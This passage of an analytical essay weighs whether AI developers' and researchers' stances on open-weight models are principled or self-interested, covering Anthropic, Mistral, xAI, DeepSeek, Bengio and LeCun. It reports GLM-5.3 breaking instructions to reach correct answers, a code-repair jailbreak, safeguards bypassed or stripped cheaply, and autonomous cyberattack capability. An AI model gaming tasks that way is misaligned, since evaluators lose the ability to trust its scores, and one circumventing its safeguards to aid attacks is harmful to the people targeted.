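Amodei wrote that he had held these views "consistently for many years" and cited his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* as evidence. The essay set out both fears in January 2026, six months before the dispute over the letter, so he did not invent them in reply to the letter. But the essay is too recent to show that he had held them for many years.

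Amodei's claim that Anthropic never advocated a ban is harder to check, because lobbying is mostly private. According to PPC Land's summary of an Axios report, a source said that leading laboratories or their allies had proposed a ban on open models to the administration every three to five months. The source did not name the laboratories, so this doesn't contradict Amodei.

Meanwhile, the business that restrictions might protect grew from $41 million in revenue in 2023 to $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the summary of Anthropic's share prospectus in Hetzscholdt (2026), *Anthropic S-1*. In November 2026 the company raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported.

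The consistency test works only if a company's interest changes direction, and Anthropic's only got stronger. Its revenue grew more than a hundredfold in two years, and by the time of the January essay it already had billions of dollars in annual revenue to protect. Even if Amodei's views did stay the same while revenue grew, that doesn't show they were principled, because a company that warned about open weights only to protect its sales would have said much the same things throughout.

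Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is a useful check because investors read it to learn what could lose them money. Zhou (2026) reports in *The China Clause* that it includes a warning that tighter AI regulation in the West could let competitors in less regulated regions innovate and grow faster. Those competitors would include the Chinese laboratories that dominate open weights. The warning is weak evidence against the idea that Anthropic simply expects to profit from regulation, because companies use a prospectus to list every risk their lawyers can think of.

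Anthropic may also have less to fear from open models than its critics assume. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), written before the filing, argued that open-weight models were narrowing the gap on benchmarks but did not replace the integration and support that keep large customers. Kimi K3 has since made the price difference more obvious. If PitchBook was right about those customers, limits on open weights would still help Anthropic, but the company would not need them to survive.

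*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus by a writer who follows AI safety, concludes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but won't slow frontier development unless the whole industry does. A company might take this position because it is careful and expects less careful rivals to overtake it, or because it wants its rivals slowed down.

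Anthropic has lost business over a principle in another dispute. In February 2026 it refused to drop its limits on the Pentagon's use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a judge blocked the blacklisting in March. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up business for some of their convictions, but it has little bearing on open weights because the limits applied to Anthropic's own models, not a competitor's.

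### When Washington restricted Fable 5

In June 2026 the government restricted Anthropic, which gave outsiders something closer to an experiment. On 12 June the company received an order to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, and they stayed off for nearly three weeks.

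Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to the directive. As the company understood it, officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It also said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, though it expected someone eventually would.

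Six weeks later, *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic, which was refusing to sign the industry letter, had already made the same argument on its own behalf.

| Point | Industry letter, 24 July | Anthropic, 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Protections should respond to "real and demonstrated harms" | Officials gave only verbal evidence, and nobody had shown Anthropic a jailbreak that led to harm |
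| Defenders | They need models as capable as those attackers use | They use the disputed capability every day |
| Cost of acting too soon | Innovation could move overseas | The same standard would stop almost all new frontier models |
| Control after release | The developer has none | Anthropic monitors use, keeps customer data for 30 days and can shut down attacks |
| Role of government | Fund computing power and evaluation tools, and avoid premature restrictions | Block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process set by law |

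The parallel is close in the first three rows. Anthropic wanted officials to show actual harm, compare its model with what was already available, and take defenders into account. Supporters of open weights ask for the same things, so Anthropic can't reasonably call their requests naive.

The parallel fails in the last two rows. Anthropic switched off its models for all customers in response to a letter. Nobody could have switched off models whose weights were already published, which is a real reason to want more evidence of safety before an open release than before a closed one. Anthropic also accepted that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but the letter cited no finding that would justify blocking one.

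Constantin's objection therefore shows a smaller inconsistency in Anthropic's position than the headline suggests. Anthropic's renewed request for mandatory testing on 27 July is more informative, because the company had just seen what an official with the power to stop a release could do to its business. Suppose, with invented figures, that after such an experience a company that sincerely wanted testing would have a 90% chance of repeating the request, and one that only wanted to burden its rivals would have a 60% chance. The ratio of 1.5 would move an observer from even odds to a 60% probability that Anthropic is sincere. I put the self-interested company's chance at 60% and not 20% because a law with clear procedures would also have protected Anthropic from an order like the one in June.

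### The GLM-5.3 report

In September Anthropic turned from its own model to a competitor's. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). They concluded that it could build complete cyberattacks by itself and that its weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious actors could do. Anthropic sells a closed alternative, so its researchers' choice of comparisons matters.

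The main comparison, reported in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), was with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in April. On ExploitBench, where a model has to turn a known bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 tasks that involved taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero on those tasks, and Anthropic interpreted the change as crossing a threshold.

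Including GLM-5.2 was the right choice because anyone could already download it, which makes it the natural baseline for the marginal risk of publishing its successor. But a rise from zero to 4% is small to call a threshold, and on the second test alone, it could be due to luck. If each model made one attempt at each task and the two were equally good, all four successes would have gone to the newer model about one time in 16.

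Findings from evaluators with no closed model to sell make it much less likely that Anthropic was right by luck. Twelve days before Anthropic's report, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, as the news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular saw it succeed at multi-stage attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular also caught it breaking instructions to get correct answers, which is a reason to check how any model earned its score.

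Not all measurements put GLM-5.3 as close to the frontier as Anthropic's two tests do. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that it scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier on an index that combines many cybersecurity tests. Since GLM-5.3 launched in August, this suggests that closed models had reached its level before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic may have picked the tests on which GLM-5.3 came closest or the ones that matter most to attackers, and either choice would produce the same gap.

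Anthropic's claim about safeguards has less outside support. In its simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on the safeguarded Claude models, but Anthropic was comparing a competitor's product with its own. Attackers could also use other closed models, and in June Anthropic itself said that GPT-5.5 had the capability that worried officials. To estimate what GLM-5.3 adds to attackers' options, one would want to try the same techniques on every model of similar ability.

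Z.ai disputes that the release was careless. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that it held back the weights for about two weeks to assess and strengthen the safeguards, and limited the most sensitive functions of its own service to verified users. Neither precaution restrains someone who has downloaded the model. Vonk, who usually argues for running models locally, put the cost of removing its safeguards at about $1,200. So even much more care from Z.ai might not have prevented the problem, and Anthropic's complaint is really about publishing weights this capable at all.

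The report is least even-handed about benefits. Its introduction credits Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview with helping trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but includes only one sentence, with no figure, on the possibility that GLM-5.3 helps defenders too. Yet Anthropic had evidence that it could. One of its researchers had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read a visitor's files. Anthropic rightly presented this as a danger, but a browser maker could have used the same model to find and fix the bugs.

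Anthropic's standard of proof had also shifted since June, when it thought it important that no jailbreak had led to actual harm. In September, success in a sandbox was enough. The difference is partly justified, because the June case involved minor, known flaws, while the September case involved complete attacks with a model that nobody can withdraw. But Anthropic should say whether a laboratory test is good evidence of danger before it knows whose model is being tested.

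### Sacks's charge and Amodei's answer

David Sacks says that Anthropic uses fear to win rules that only it can easily meet. In August he added that a "DMV for AI", named after the American offices that issue driving licences, would leave models waiting for approval while China carried on without one. In a post quoted by Fortune, he said that Amodei thinks the most advanced AI is too powerful to distribute widely, while people like himself think it is too powerful to leave in a few hands.

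Amodei replied that whether a rule leads to regulatory capture depends on its content. He said Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt developers with low revenue, low training costs or less capable models. The transparency rules Anthropic proposed in July 2025 would have applied to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research and capital, according to PPC Land. Anthropic's own revenue that year was about 46 times the revenue threshold.

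The exemptions partly answer the charge, because they protect a university or start-up that publishes a modest model. Mishcon de Reya called exempting smaller developers the right structure, though it did not think AI laboratories should set the thresholds alone. But a start-up with a modest model was never much threat to Anthropic. Capable open models are the ones that take its customers, and a rule for "all sufficiently capable models" would cover them however small the company behind them. Amodei could fairly reply that a dangerous model is no safer because a small company made it. Both points are correct, so the exemptions can't show whether he is acting on principle or out of self-interest.

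Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, sided with Amodei, comparing AI to restaurants. Large chains find it easier to comply with food safety rules, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that regulation need not destroy competition. It is weaker for AI because only a handful of companies can afford to train a leading model, so losing two or three would noticeably reduce competition.

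A more direct way to separate the two explanations is to ask whether Anthropic would support provisions requiring the government to pay for the tests of open models and finish them within, say, 30 days. Anthropic would lose nothing important under these provisions if it wanted testing for safety, but it would lose the advantage of fees and queues if it wanted to burden its rivals. Campaigning for both provisions would have given Sacks a good answer. Opposing them would be hard to explain on safety grounds, unless 30 days were too short for a proper test.

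### What result would satisfy Amodei

In his July statement, Amodei wrote that testing should show whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk, and that nobody should decide this in advance. He also pointed to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training, which might make open models safer. He would have had little reason to mention this research if he had already decided against open weights.

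But the statement falls well short of a usable stated condition. It names three areas to test (cybersecurity, biology and alignment) and calls for the tests to happen before release. It doesn't define "sufficiently capable", set a pass mark, or specify what happens to a model that fails. Anthropic has proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which would judge the models, and in June it accepted that the government could block a release. But there is still no pass mark, so Anthropic could support testing today and still object to every open model that passes.

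Amodei also wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thought this might be possible for biological weapons, because China has the same interest in preventing them. Global participation is harmless as a hope, but if he would not accept the results of American tests until China joined, no developer could satisfy him by making a safer model.

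Anthropic has come closest to naming a passing result in its work on GLM-5.3, where it treated GLM-5.2's score of zero on the control tasks as below a threshold and GLM-5.3's 4% as above it. It could turn this into a condition by saying that it does not object to publishing a model that still scores zero after a skilled team has spent a fixed sum fine-tuning it for attacks. It could set comparable limits for biology and alignment, and have an outside institute run the tests. Developers of open models would then know what to aim for, and the first model to meet the condition would show whether Anthropic kept its word when a free competitor passed.

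## Mistral, xAI and the Chinese laboratories

Most of the free models that Anthropic wants the government to test come from companies that trail Anthropic. Critics of these companies hypothesize that developers open their weights while they are behind and close them as they catch up. Lerner and Tirole's reasoning about firms that trail the leader implies the same pattern.

The hypothesis would be weakened if a developer kept publishing its best model after that model had become valuable, or if a developer that was well behind kept its weights private. "Behind" here means behind the best closed models on sale at the time, since a company can lead the open models and still trail the closed ones.

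### Mistral

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Mistral AI*. That September the company published a small model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It presented open models as an alternative to an industry run by a few companies, but it never promised to publish everything, and said in the same announcement that it would also sell proprietary models.

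While the European Union was negotiating its AI Act in 2023, Mistral argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it, also opposed strict rules on models. In November France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for model developers in place of binding rules, but the final Act still regulated models.

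In February 2024, less than three months after the political agreement on the Act, Mistral launched its strongest model, Mistral Large, without publishing the weights. Microsoft announced at the same time that it would offer the model on Azure and invest €15 million in the company. Some members of the European Parliament complained, because Mistral's supporters had presented it as an independent and open European alternative. Selling a closed model did not contradict Mistral's position, since it had asked for lighter rules on all models, but its early open models had made that position easier to defend. The investment can't explain much of the decision to withhold the weights, since €15 million was less than 1% of the roughly €2 billion at which investors had valued Mistral in December. Access to Azure's customers was probably worth more to the company.

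Mistral said that Mistral Large ranked second only to GPT-4 among models generally available through an API. It therefore closed its flagship just when it had something valuable to sell, as the hypothesis predicts.

Mistral's policy has gone back and forth since then. In July 2024 it published the weights of Large 2 for research and non-commercial use but required businesses to pay, according to Willison's *Mistral Large 2*. That October it kept Ministral 3B proprietary, according to the list of models in wikwiand-revamp.pages.dev's *Mistral AI*. Ministral 3B has only 3 billion parameters and is harmless enough that a company worried only about danger would publish it, so Mistral's reason for withholding it was presumably commercial.

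In December 2025 Mistral returned to Apache 2.0 for a flagship model, Large 3, though the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* found no information about its training data. Mistral tightened its terms again the next spring with Medium 3.5. The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5* reports that the model has a modified licence with exceptions for high-revenue companies.

Mistral offered its newest flagship, Large 4, as a paid preview on 6 October 2026. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reported the company's promise to publish the weights on 27 October, after about three weeks of testing with developers, security specialists and governments. Mistral published them on 29 October, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mistral deserves credit for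 naming a date and missing it by only two days. But it kept training the model during those three weeks, and the model's score on a test of terminal work rose from 28% to 41%. Outside testers must have spent at least part of that time on a weaker model than the one Mistral published.

By Mistral's own figures, Large 4 tied with GLM-5.3 for the lead among open models on an independent coding index. It still trailed the closed leaders. In blind comparisons, graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5's code to Large 4's 78% of the time. The hypothesis therefore predicts that Mistral would publish Large 4.

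Mistral's customers also pay partly for the openness. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that Mistral pitched Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. That worry is reasonable after the order in June that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. A bank that holds the weights can't be cut off this way. It may still pay Mistral to adapt or host the model, so an open flagship can be good business even for a company that sells access.

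### xAI and Musk's rule

Elon Musk sued OpenAI on 29 February 2024, and on 17 March his own company, xAI, published the weights of Grok-1 under Apache 2.0. The release helped him in the dispute, because he could hardly accuse OpenAI of secrecy while xAI published nothing. xAI also gave up little by publishing these weights. They dated from October 2023, before the further training that turned the model into a chatbot, according to cur.at, and xAI announced Grok-1.5 eleven days after the release.

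When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk said that the company's general approach was to publish each model once the next one was mature. This rule is defensible, since publishing a superseded model usually adds little risk. It also gives outsiders a standard to judge him by.

| Model | When a newer model replaced it | Weights published | Licence | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | Weeks after its release | March 2024 | Apache 2.0 | Kept within a week |
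| Grok 2.5 | February 2025 | August 2025 | xAI's own | "A few months" became six |
| Grok 3 | July 2025 | Not a year after the promise | None yet | February 2026, missed |

The licence terms also became narrower. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* described the Grok 2.5 licence as restrictive and non-commercial. An engineer quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* said it had "some anti-competitive terms".

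When Musk released Grok 2.5, he promised to open Grok 3 in about six months, as reported in Alomar's *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk* (2025). In February 2026, when the release was due, someone asked him whether xAI would open the model, and he answered "Yes". TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) described this answer as fulfilling the pledge, but he had only repeated it. *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* reported that the weights were still private about a year after the original promise.

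By then anyone could download much better models, so neither danger nor lost sales explains the delay well. The reason may simply be neglect, but that is also evidence about motive, because someone who thinks the public is entitled to these models would presumably remember to publish them.

In his lawsuit, Musk complained that OpenAI had kept the design of GPT-4, then its newest model, secret, but xAI keeps its newest models closed too. He can reply that OpenAI took donations, including his, as a nonprofit that talked about openness, and that xAI made no such promise. That distinction is fair and would justify the lawsuit as a complaint about broken promises, but it wouldn't show that Musk thinks AI companies in general should be open.

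xAI has also opened other things under pressure. In 2026 users discovered that its coding tool, Grok Build, could upload an entire directory from their computers to xAI's servers. One said it had taken passwords and private documents. xAI disabled the feature and published the tool's code under an Apache licence, as Willison reported. This was a sensible response, because outsiders could then check what the tool did. But any company trying to regain its users' trust might have done the same.

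### DeepSeek's promise and its investors

DeepSeek is a better test, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, promised to stay open and the company's interests then changed. In a 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, the interviewer pointed out that OpenAI and Mistral had both moved from open to closed and asked whether DeepSeek would do the same. Liang answered, "We will not change to closed source." He said openness was more a cultural act than a commercial one, and that it earned the company respect and attracted staff.

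The promise was clear, but by Liang's own account keeping it required little sacrifice. At the time, his hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for everything and DeepSeek had no plans to raise money. He also said that publishing models and papers did "not cost us anything", because closed models give only temporary protection and a company's lasting advantage is its team.

In spring 2026 DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round. Liang contributed 20 billion himself, Tencent 10 billion and a state AI fund 1 billion, according to Sinocism (2026). DeepSeek had previously kept to a principle of no fundraising, no stock market listing and no commercialisation. The Information (2026) attributed the change to the company's alarm at Anthropic's Mythos.

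A transcript of Liang's four-hour meeting with investors leaked that July. He has not confirmed it, and the translations differ in places. *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (Wu, 2026) quotes him as saying that DeepSeek would keep publishing and that its strongest model "may also be open-sourced". The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* summarised this as "likely". Both wordings are weaker than what he said in 2024, though translation may explain the difference.

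His reasons had also become more commercial. He saw no benefit in closing the models, and said that openness had no effect on revenue because few others could run them as cheaply as DeepSeek could. He even hoped that competitors would deploy them. Founders have more reason to make this claim about revenue to investors than to any other audience, so an observer should discount it somewhat. But if Liang believed it, he didn't think he was making a sacrifice, so continued publication is weak evidence of whether he would make one.

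DeepSeek's licence is better evidence. DeepSeek has published every model since R1 under the MIT licence, so, as ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* points out, it earns nothing when a company runs one on its own machines. A clause like Mistral's or Meta's, charging only large companies, would have brought in some money with little effect on anyone else. DeepSeek has not added one, despite having investors to satisfy, and by October it had published another open model, V4.1 Flash.

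Liang's restraint on prices did not last as long. He told investors that DeepSeek wanted only a reasonable profit and that doubling its prices would barely reduce demand. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek raised its output prices on 16 August to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. DeepSeek may have needed the money for chips, but the increase shows that a founder's description of company policy can quickly go out of date.

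Liang has not said what would make him keep a model closed. ChinaTalk noted that the dangers of advanced AI never came up in the four hours. If DeepSeek withheld a model over safety concerns, outsiders would have no earlier statement to compare the decision with.

### Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai

Alibaba has published more widely used open models than anyone else, but it has repeatedly kept its strongest models closed. In 2025 it published two smaller Qwen3 models but withheld the largest, Qwen3-Max, as it had earlier Max models, according to *Alibaba expands Qwen3 family with 1 trillion parameter Max*. It opened a flagship, Qwen3.5, in February 2026. It later offered Qwen3.7-Max only through its own cloud service, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours*. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* placed that model among the best built in China.

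Alibaba again withheld the weights of its flagship model when it launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships. The contrast holds for Qwen3.5 but not for earlier Max models, which were also closed. Сизов (2026), in *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту*, reports Alibaba's statements that Qwen4-Max beat Claude Fable 5.1 in coding tests and that smaller versions would follow. Сизов adds that Alibaba had strengthened its safeguards after incidents that raised concern about cyberattacks using open-weight models.

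The new danger might explain why Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max, but not why it withheld Qwen3-Max a year earlier. Alibaba could now let outsiders tell the two motives apart by publishing Qwen3-Max, and it would lose little by doing so because free models have since overtaken that model.

Moonshot and Z.ai moved in the opposite direction, from selling closed flagships in 2024 to publishing open models in 2025. Moonshot published Kimi K2 and Z.ai published GLM-4.5 after DeepSeek's R1 had shown how much attention a free model could attract. By August, Beebom counted both among the leading open models. The timing suggests that the two companies were responding to competition more than acting on a founding conviction.

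The Chinese laboratories have kept publishing weights as their models improved. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which alarmed Washington in July 2026, entered a ranking of website-building ability in first place, ahead of every closed model. Moonshot had already promised to publish its weights, and by October Mistral was including it in comparisons of open models. Z.ai was a listed company by January 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, so it had shareholders to answer to when it published GLM-5.3 that year. Anthropic and several independent testers found GLM-5.3 capable of serious attacks. Its release is evidence that Z.ai was committed to openness or had a strong commercial need for it, but it is not evidence that the company was cautious.

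### Why Chinese laboratories publish

Foreign customers may not want to send their data to a Chinese company's servers. If so, a laboratory loses few foreign sales by letting Western companies host its models, and gains users it could not otherwise reach. Mozilla found that seven of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, were Chinese models with open weights. This shows strong demand for the models, but it does not show whether customers would pay the Chinese developers directly. Alibaba still offers closed access, so it evidently thinks some customers will pay for it.

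A shortage of computing power is another possible reason for releasing models openly. American export controls limit the chips these companies can buy, and a laboratory that can't serve every customer loses less by letting others run its models. Liang called computing power DeepSeek's biggest constraint and said he had once set a high price because he feared too much demand. Yet he also told investors that demand, not computing power, would limit sales to businesses. The shortage explains the difference between companies better than it explains DeepSeek's policy. Alibaba and ByteDance have large data centres and keep their best models closed, while the start-ups have fewer chips and publish theirs. But the large companies also have more customers to sell to already, which would produce the same pattern.

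State policy seems to matter less. The state fund supplied 2% of DeepSeek's round. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang said the government would not give the company "a single cent", but he was reassuring investors and shouldn't be taken literally. Still, if Beijing required openness, Alibaba could not have kept Qwen4-Max closed. The government may welcome open models because they spread Chinese technology abroad, while letting each company decide whether to release them.

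Conviction plausibly explains part of DeepSeek's openness, since its founder defended openness before R1 made it popular. It is a less plausible explanation for Moonshot and Z.ai, which changed policy after a rival had shown that openness worked.

### How well the hypothesis fits

| Developer and model | Rank at release | What the developer sells | Licence | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
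| Mistral Large, February 2024 | Second to GPT-4, by Mistral's account | Access, later also computing and custom installations | Commercial | Weights and training data |
| Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | Behind the closed leaders | The same | Apache 2.0 | Training data |
| xAI Grok-1, March 2024 | Well behind GPT-4 | Subscriptions, later also API access | Apache 2.0 | Chatbot version, training data |
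| xAI Grok 2.5, August 2025 | Two generations old | Subscriptions and API access | xAI's own | Newer models, training data |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Close behind OpenAI's best | API access | MIT | Training data |
| Moonshot Kimi K2, July 2025 | Among the best open models | Subscriptions and API access | Modified MIT | Training data |
| Z.ai GLM-4.5, July 2025 | Among the best open models | Subscriptions and API access | MIT | Training data |
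| Alibaba Qwen4-Max, November 2026 | Near the top in coding, by Alibaba's account | Cloud services | Commercial | Weights and training data |

The hypothesis fits Mistral in 2024 and Alibaba in 2026, since each kept a flagship model closed when it thought the model was near the frontier. It also fits the market as a whole. According to Mozilla, the four highest-scoring models on a general capability index on 1 September 2026 were closed, and the next four were open. But openness may also be one reason some developers stay behind, because a developer that gives its models away earns less and can afford fewer chips.

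A company's rank does not always predict whether it releases its models openly. Alibaba closed Qwen3-Max while it still trailed the American leaders, and xAI kept Grok 3 closed after free models had passed it. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai came much closer to the front without closing their models. Having customers ready to buy access seems to predict a company's policy better than its rank does. Alibaba has a cloud business and xAI has a social network, while the start-ups depend more on strangers trying their models.

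None of the companies that kept publishing has clearly overtaken the closed leaders in every area. The hypothesis's boldest prediction is about a developer that has done so, and nobody has tested it yet.

### Principle in a developer that trails

A trailing developer can publish out of conviction, and might do so even if it had more to lose. But because publishing also suits it, its releases are weak evidence of that conviction.

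Closing models after catching up is also ambiguous evidence, because a principled developer worried about marginal risk would also publish while behind and hesitate once ahead. The hypothesis could be true of every company here even if none of them is cynical.

A developer's behaviour after it catches up is more informative. A principled developer would publish its flagship while customers were still paying for it, unless tests had found a danger it could name. It would also open any model it had held back once free models matched that model. It would not tighten its licences as its sales grew or make people wait longer for older models. xAI has moved in the wrong direction on both, from Apache 2.0 to a restrictive licence and from a wait of a few months to one of more than a year.

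DeepSeek may face this test soon. The Information reported that DeepSeek was considering a stock market listing in Shanghai in 2027, though according to ChinaTalk the leak led Liang to postpone his plans. If DeepSeek lists, builds a model as good as the best closed ones, and still publishes under the MIT licence the same weights it sells access to, that would be strong evidence that Liang meant what he said in 2024. Publishing the model might still be a mistake if it could break into company networks.

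## Researchers who changed position, and researchers who changed employer

A company's interests usually change over several years, while its models improve and its staff come and go, so it is hard to say which of these changed its policy. A researcher can change employer in a day, when little else about the person or the models on the market has changed, so a sudden change of opinion after the move would point to the job. When researchers change their minds while keeping the same job, the job is a poor explanation, and it makes more sense to ask what they had learned.

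Economists would also compare the researcher who moved with a similar colleague who stayed. The difference between how much their views changed estimates the effect of the move, provided that both would otherwise have changed alike. That condition is hard to meet because researchers choose employers they agree with, and employers choose researchers for the same reason, so the change of opinion may have caused the change of job.

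Researchers also have interests other than money. Someone famous for giving software away has a reputation to protect. A university group that can't afford to train large models needs other people's weights, and most of us want our colleagues' respect. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest "from all sides" has taken over the discussion. Access to models is an interest too, but it complicates the comparison. Staff at a closed laboratory can use models that nobody outside has seen, so they may change their minds because they are better informed.

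### Bengio's change of view

Yoshua Bengio founded Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. He practised open science for most of his career, and his university group gave away Theano, one of the first widely used deep learning libraries. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. In Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, he explained that progress had sped up unexpectedly and wrote, "I probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago".

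In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" about where AI was heading. That was roughly when he began to understand that very powerful systems might cause a catastrophe, for example by escaping human control. The two accounts, given almost three years apart, agree on the date. They also fit the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022, which was new evidence of how fast the technology was moving.

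Bengio sees more benefit in open weights than his reputation suggests. In a talk for the safety organisation FAR.AI, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he began by saying that open weights speed up research, including safety research, and spread power. His own group uses the leading open models. But he said that once an open model has dangerous capabilities, nobody can keep it from bad actors. In April 2026 he told Fortune that open models could eventually be more dangerous than Claude Mythos, because publishing a model that finds and exploits software flaws would give criminals that ability.

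The consistency test applies well to Bengio. In 2023 he was still a professor and the head of Mila, and he had no closed model to sell. Limits on open weights could also have deprived his group of models it used. Sutskever's view, by contrast, changed as OpenAI's sales were growing. In 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI and depends on donors, many of whom share his fears. He now has an interest in keeping his view, but that can't explain why he adopted it two years earlier. Outsiders can't tell how much the attention that warnings attract has mattered to him.

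Bengio still wants scientists to publish, but makes an exception for dangerous weights. A paper he co-wrote in September 2025, summarised on FAR.AI's *Yoshua Bengio* page, identifies 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models and calls for researchers to be open about their methods and evaluations as well as their weights. He has named hacking as a dangerous capability, but in these statements he doesn't say what score would make a model too dangerous or who would decide.

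Bengio's fellow prizewinner LeCun saw the same models arrive and, according to Fortune, does not think today's systems pose catastrophic risks. The new evidence therefore didn't lead every expert to Bengio's view, although that doesn't show whether Bengio or LeCun read it correctly.

### LeCun before and after Meta

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. When he defended open models there, openness suited Meta, which had almost no model sales to lose. He left to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which builds "world models", AI systems meant to understand the physical world, remember and plan. Smith (2025) reported that he was seeking investment in the company at a valuation of about $3.5 billion less than a month after announcing his departure. His wealth now depends partly on technology that AMI Labs could choose not to release.

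LeCun has continued to support openness. His startup, AMI Labs, plans to work "with the global academic research community via open publications and open source", according to *Who's behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's 'world model' startup*, and he is keeping his professorship at New York University. VKTR reports that the company has promised to publish its findings and substantial portions of its code. In March 2026 LeCun said that its first models would come "quickly", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). French Tech Journal lists research the company has already published, including a study on simplifying the part of a world model that makes predictions.

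LeCun is also involved in Project Tapestry, which the AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched to train frontier open models jointly. Each institution would keep control of its data and could adapt the shared model to its needs.

LeCun has praised openness no less since leaving Meta, which is modest evidence that he believes in it and wasn't only pleasing his employer. It is only modest because openness may still serve his interests. AMI Labs does not expect to have a product to sell for about five years, according to the encyclopedia entry *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*, so it loses little by publishing now and may find it easier to recruit academics. VKTR compares it to OpenAI in 2015, which was in much the same position. AMI Labs also plans to license its technology to industry, and its promise to publish "substantial" parts of the code leaves it free to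 withhold whatever turns out to sell. We will have better evidence once AMI Labs has a model that customers would pay for and decides whether to give it away.

We can infer less about Meta from his departure. The company launched its first closed flagship a few months after he left, but the timing doesn't show that he would have prevented the launch or that he left because of it.

### Ball's first two weeks at OpenAI

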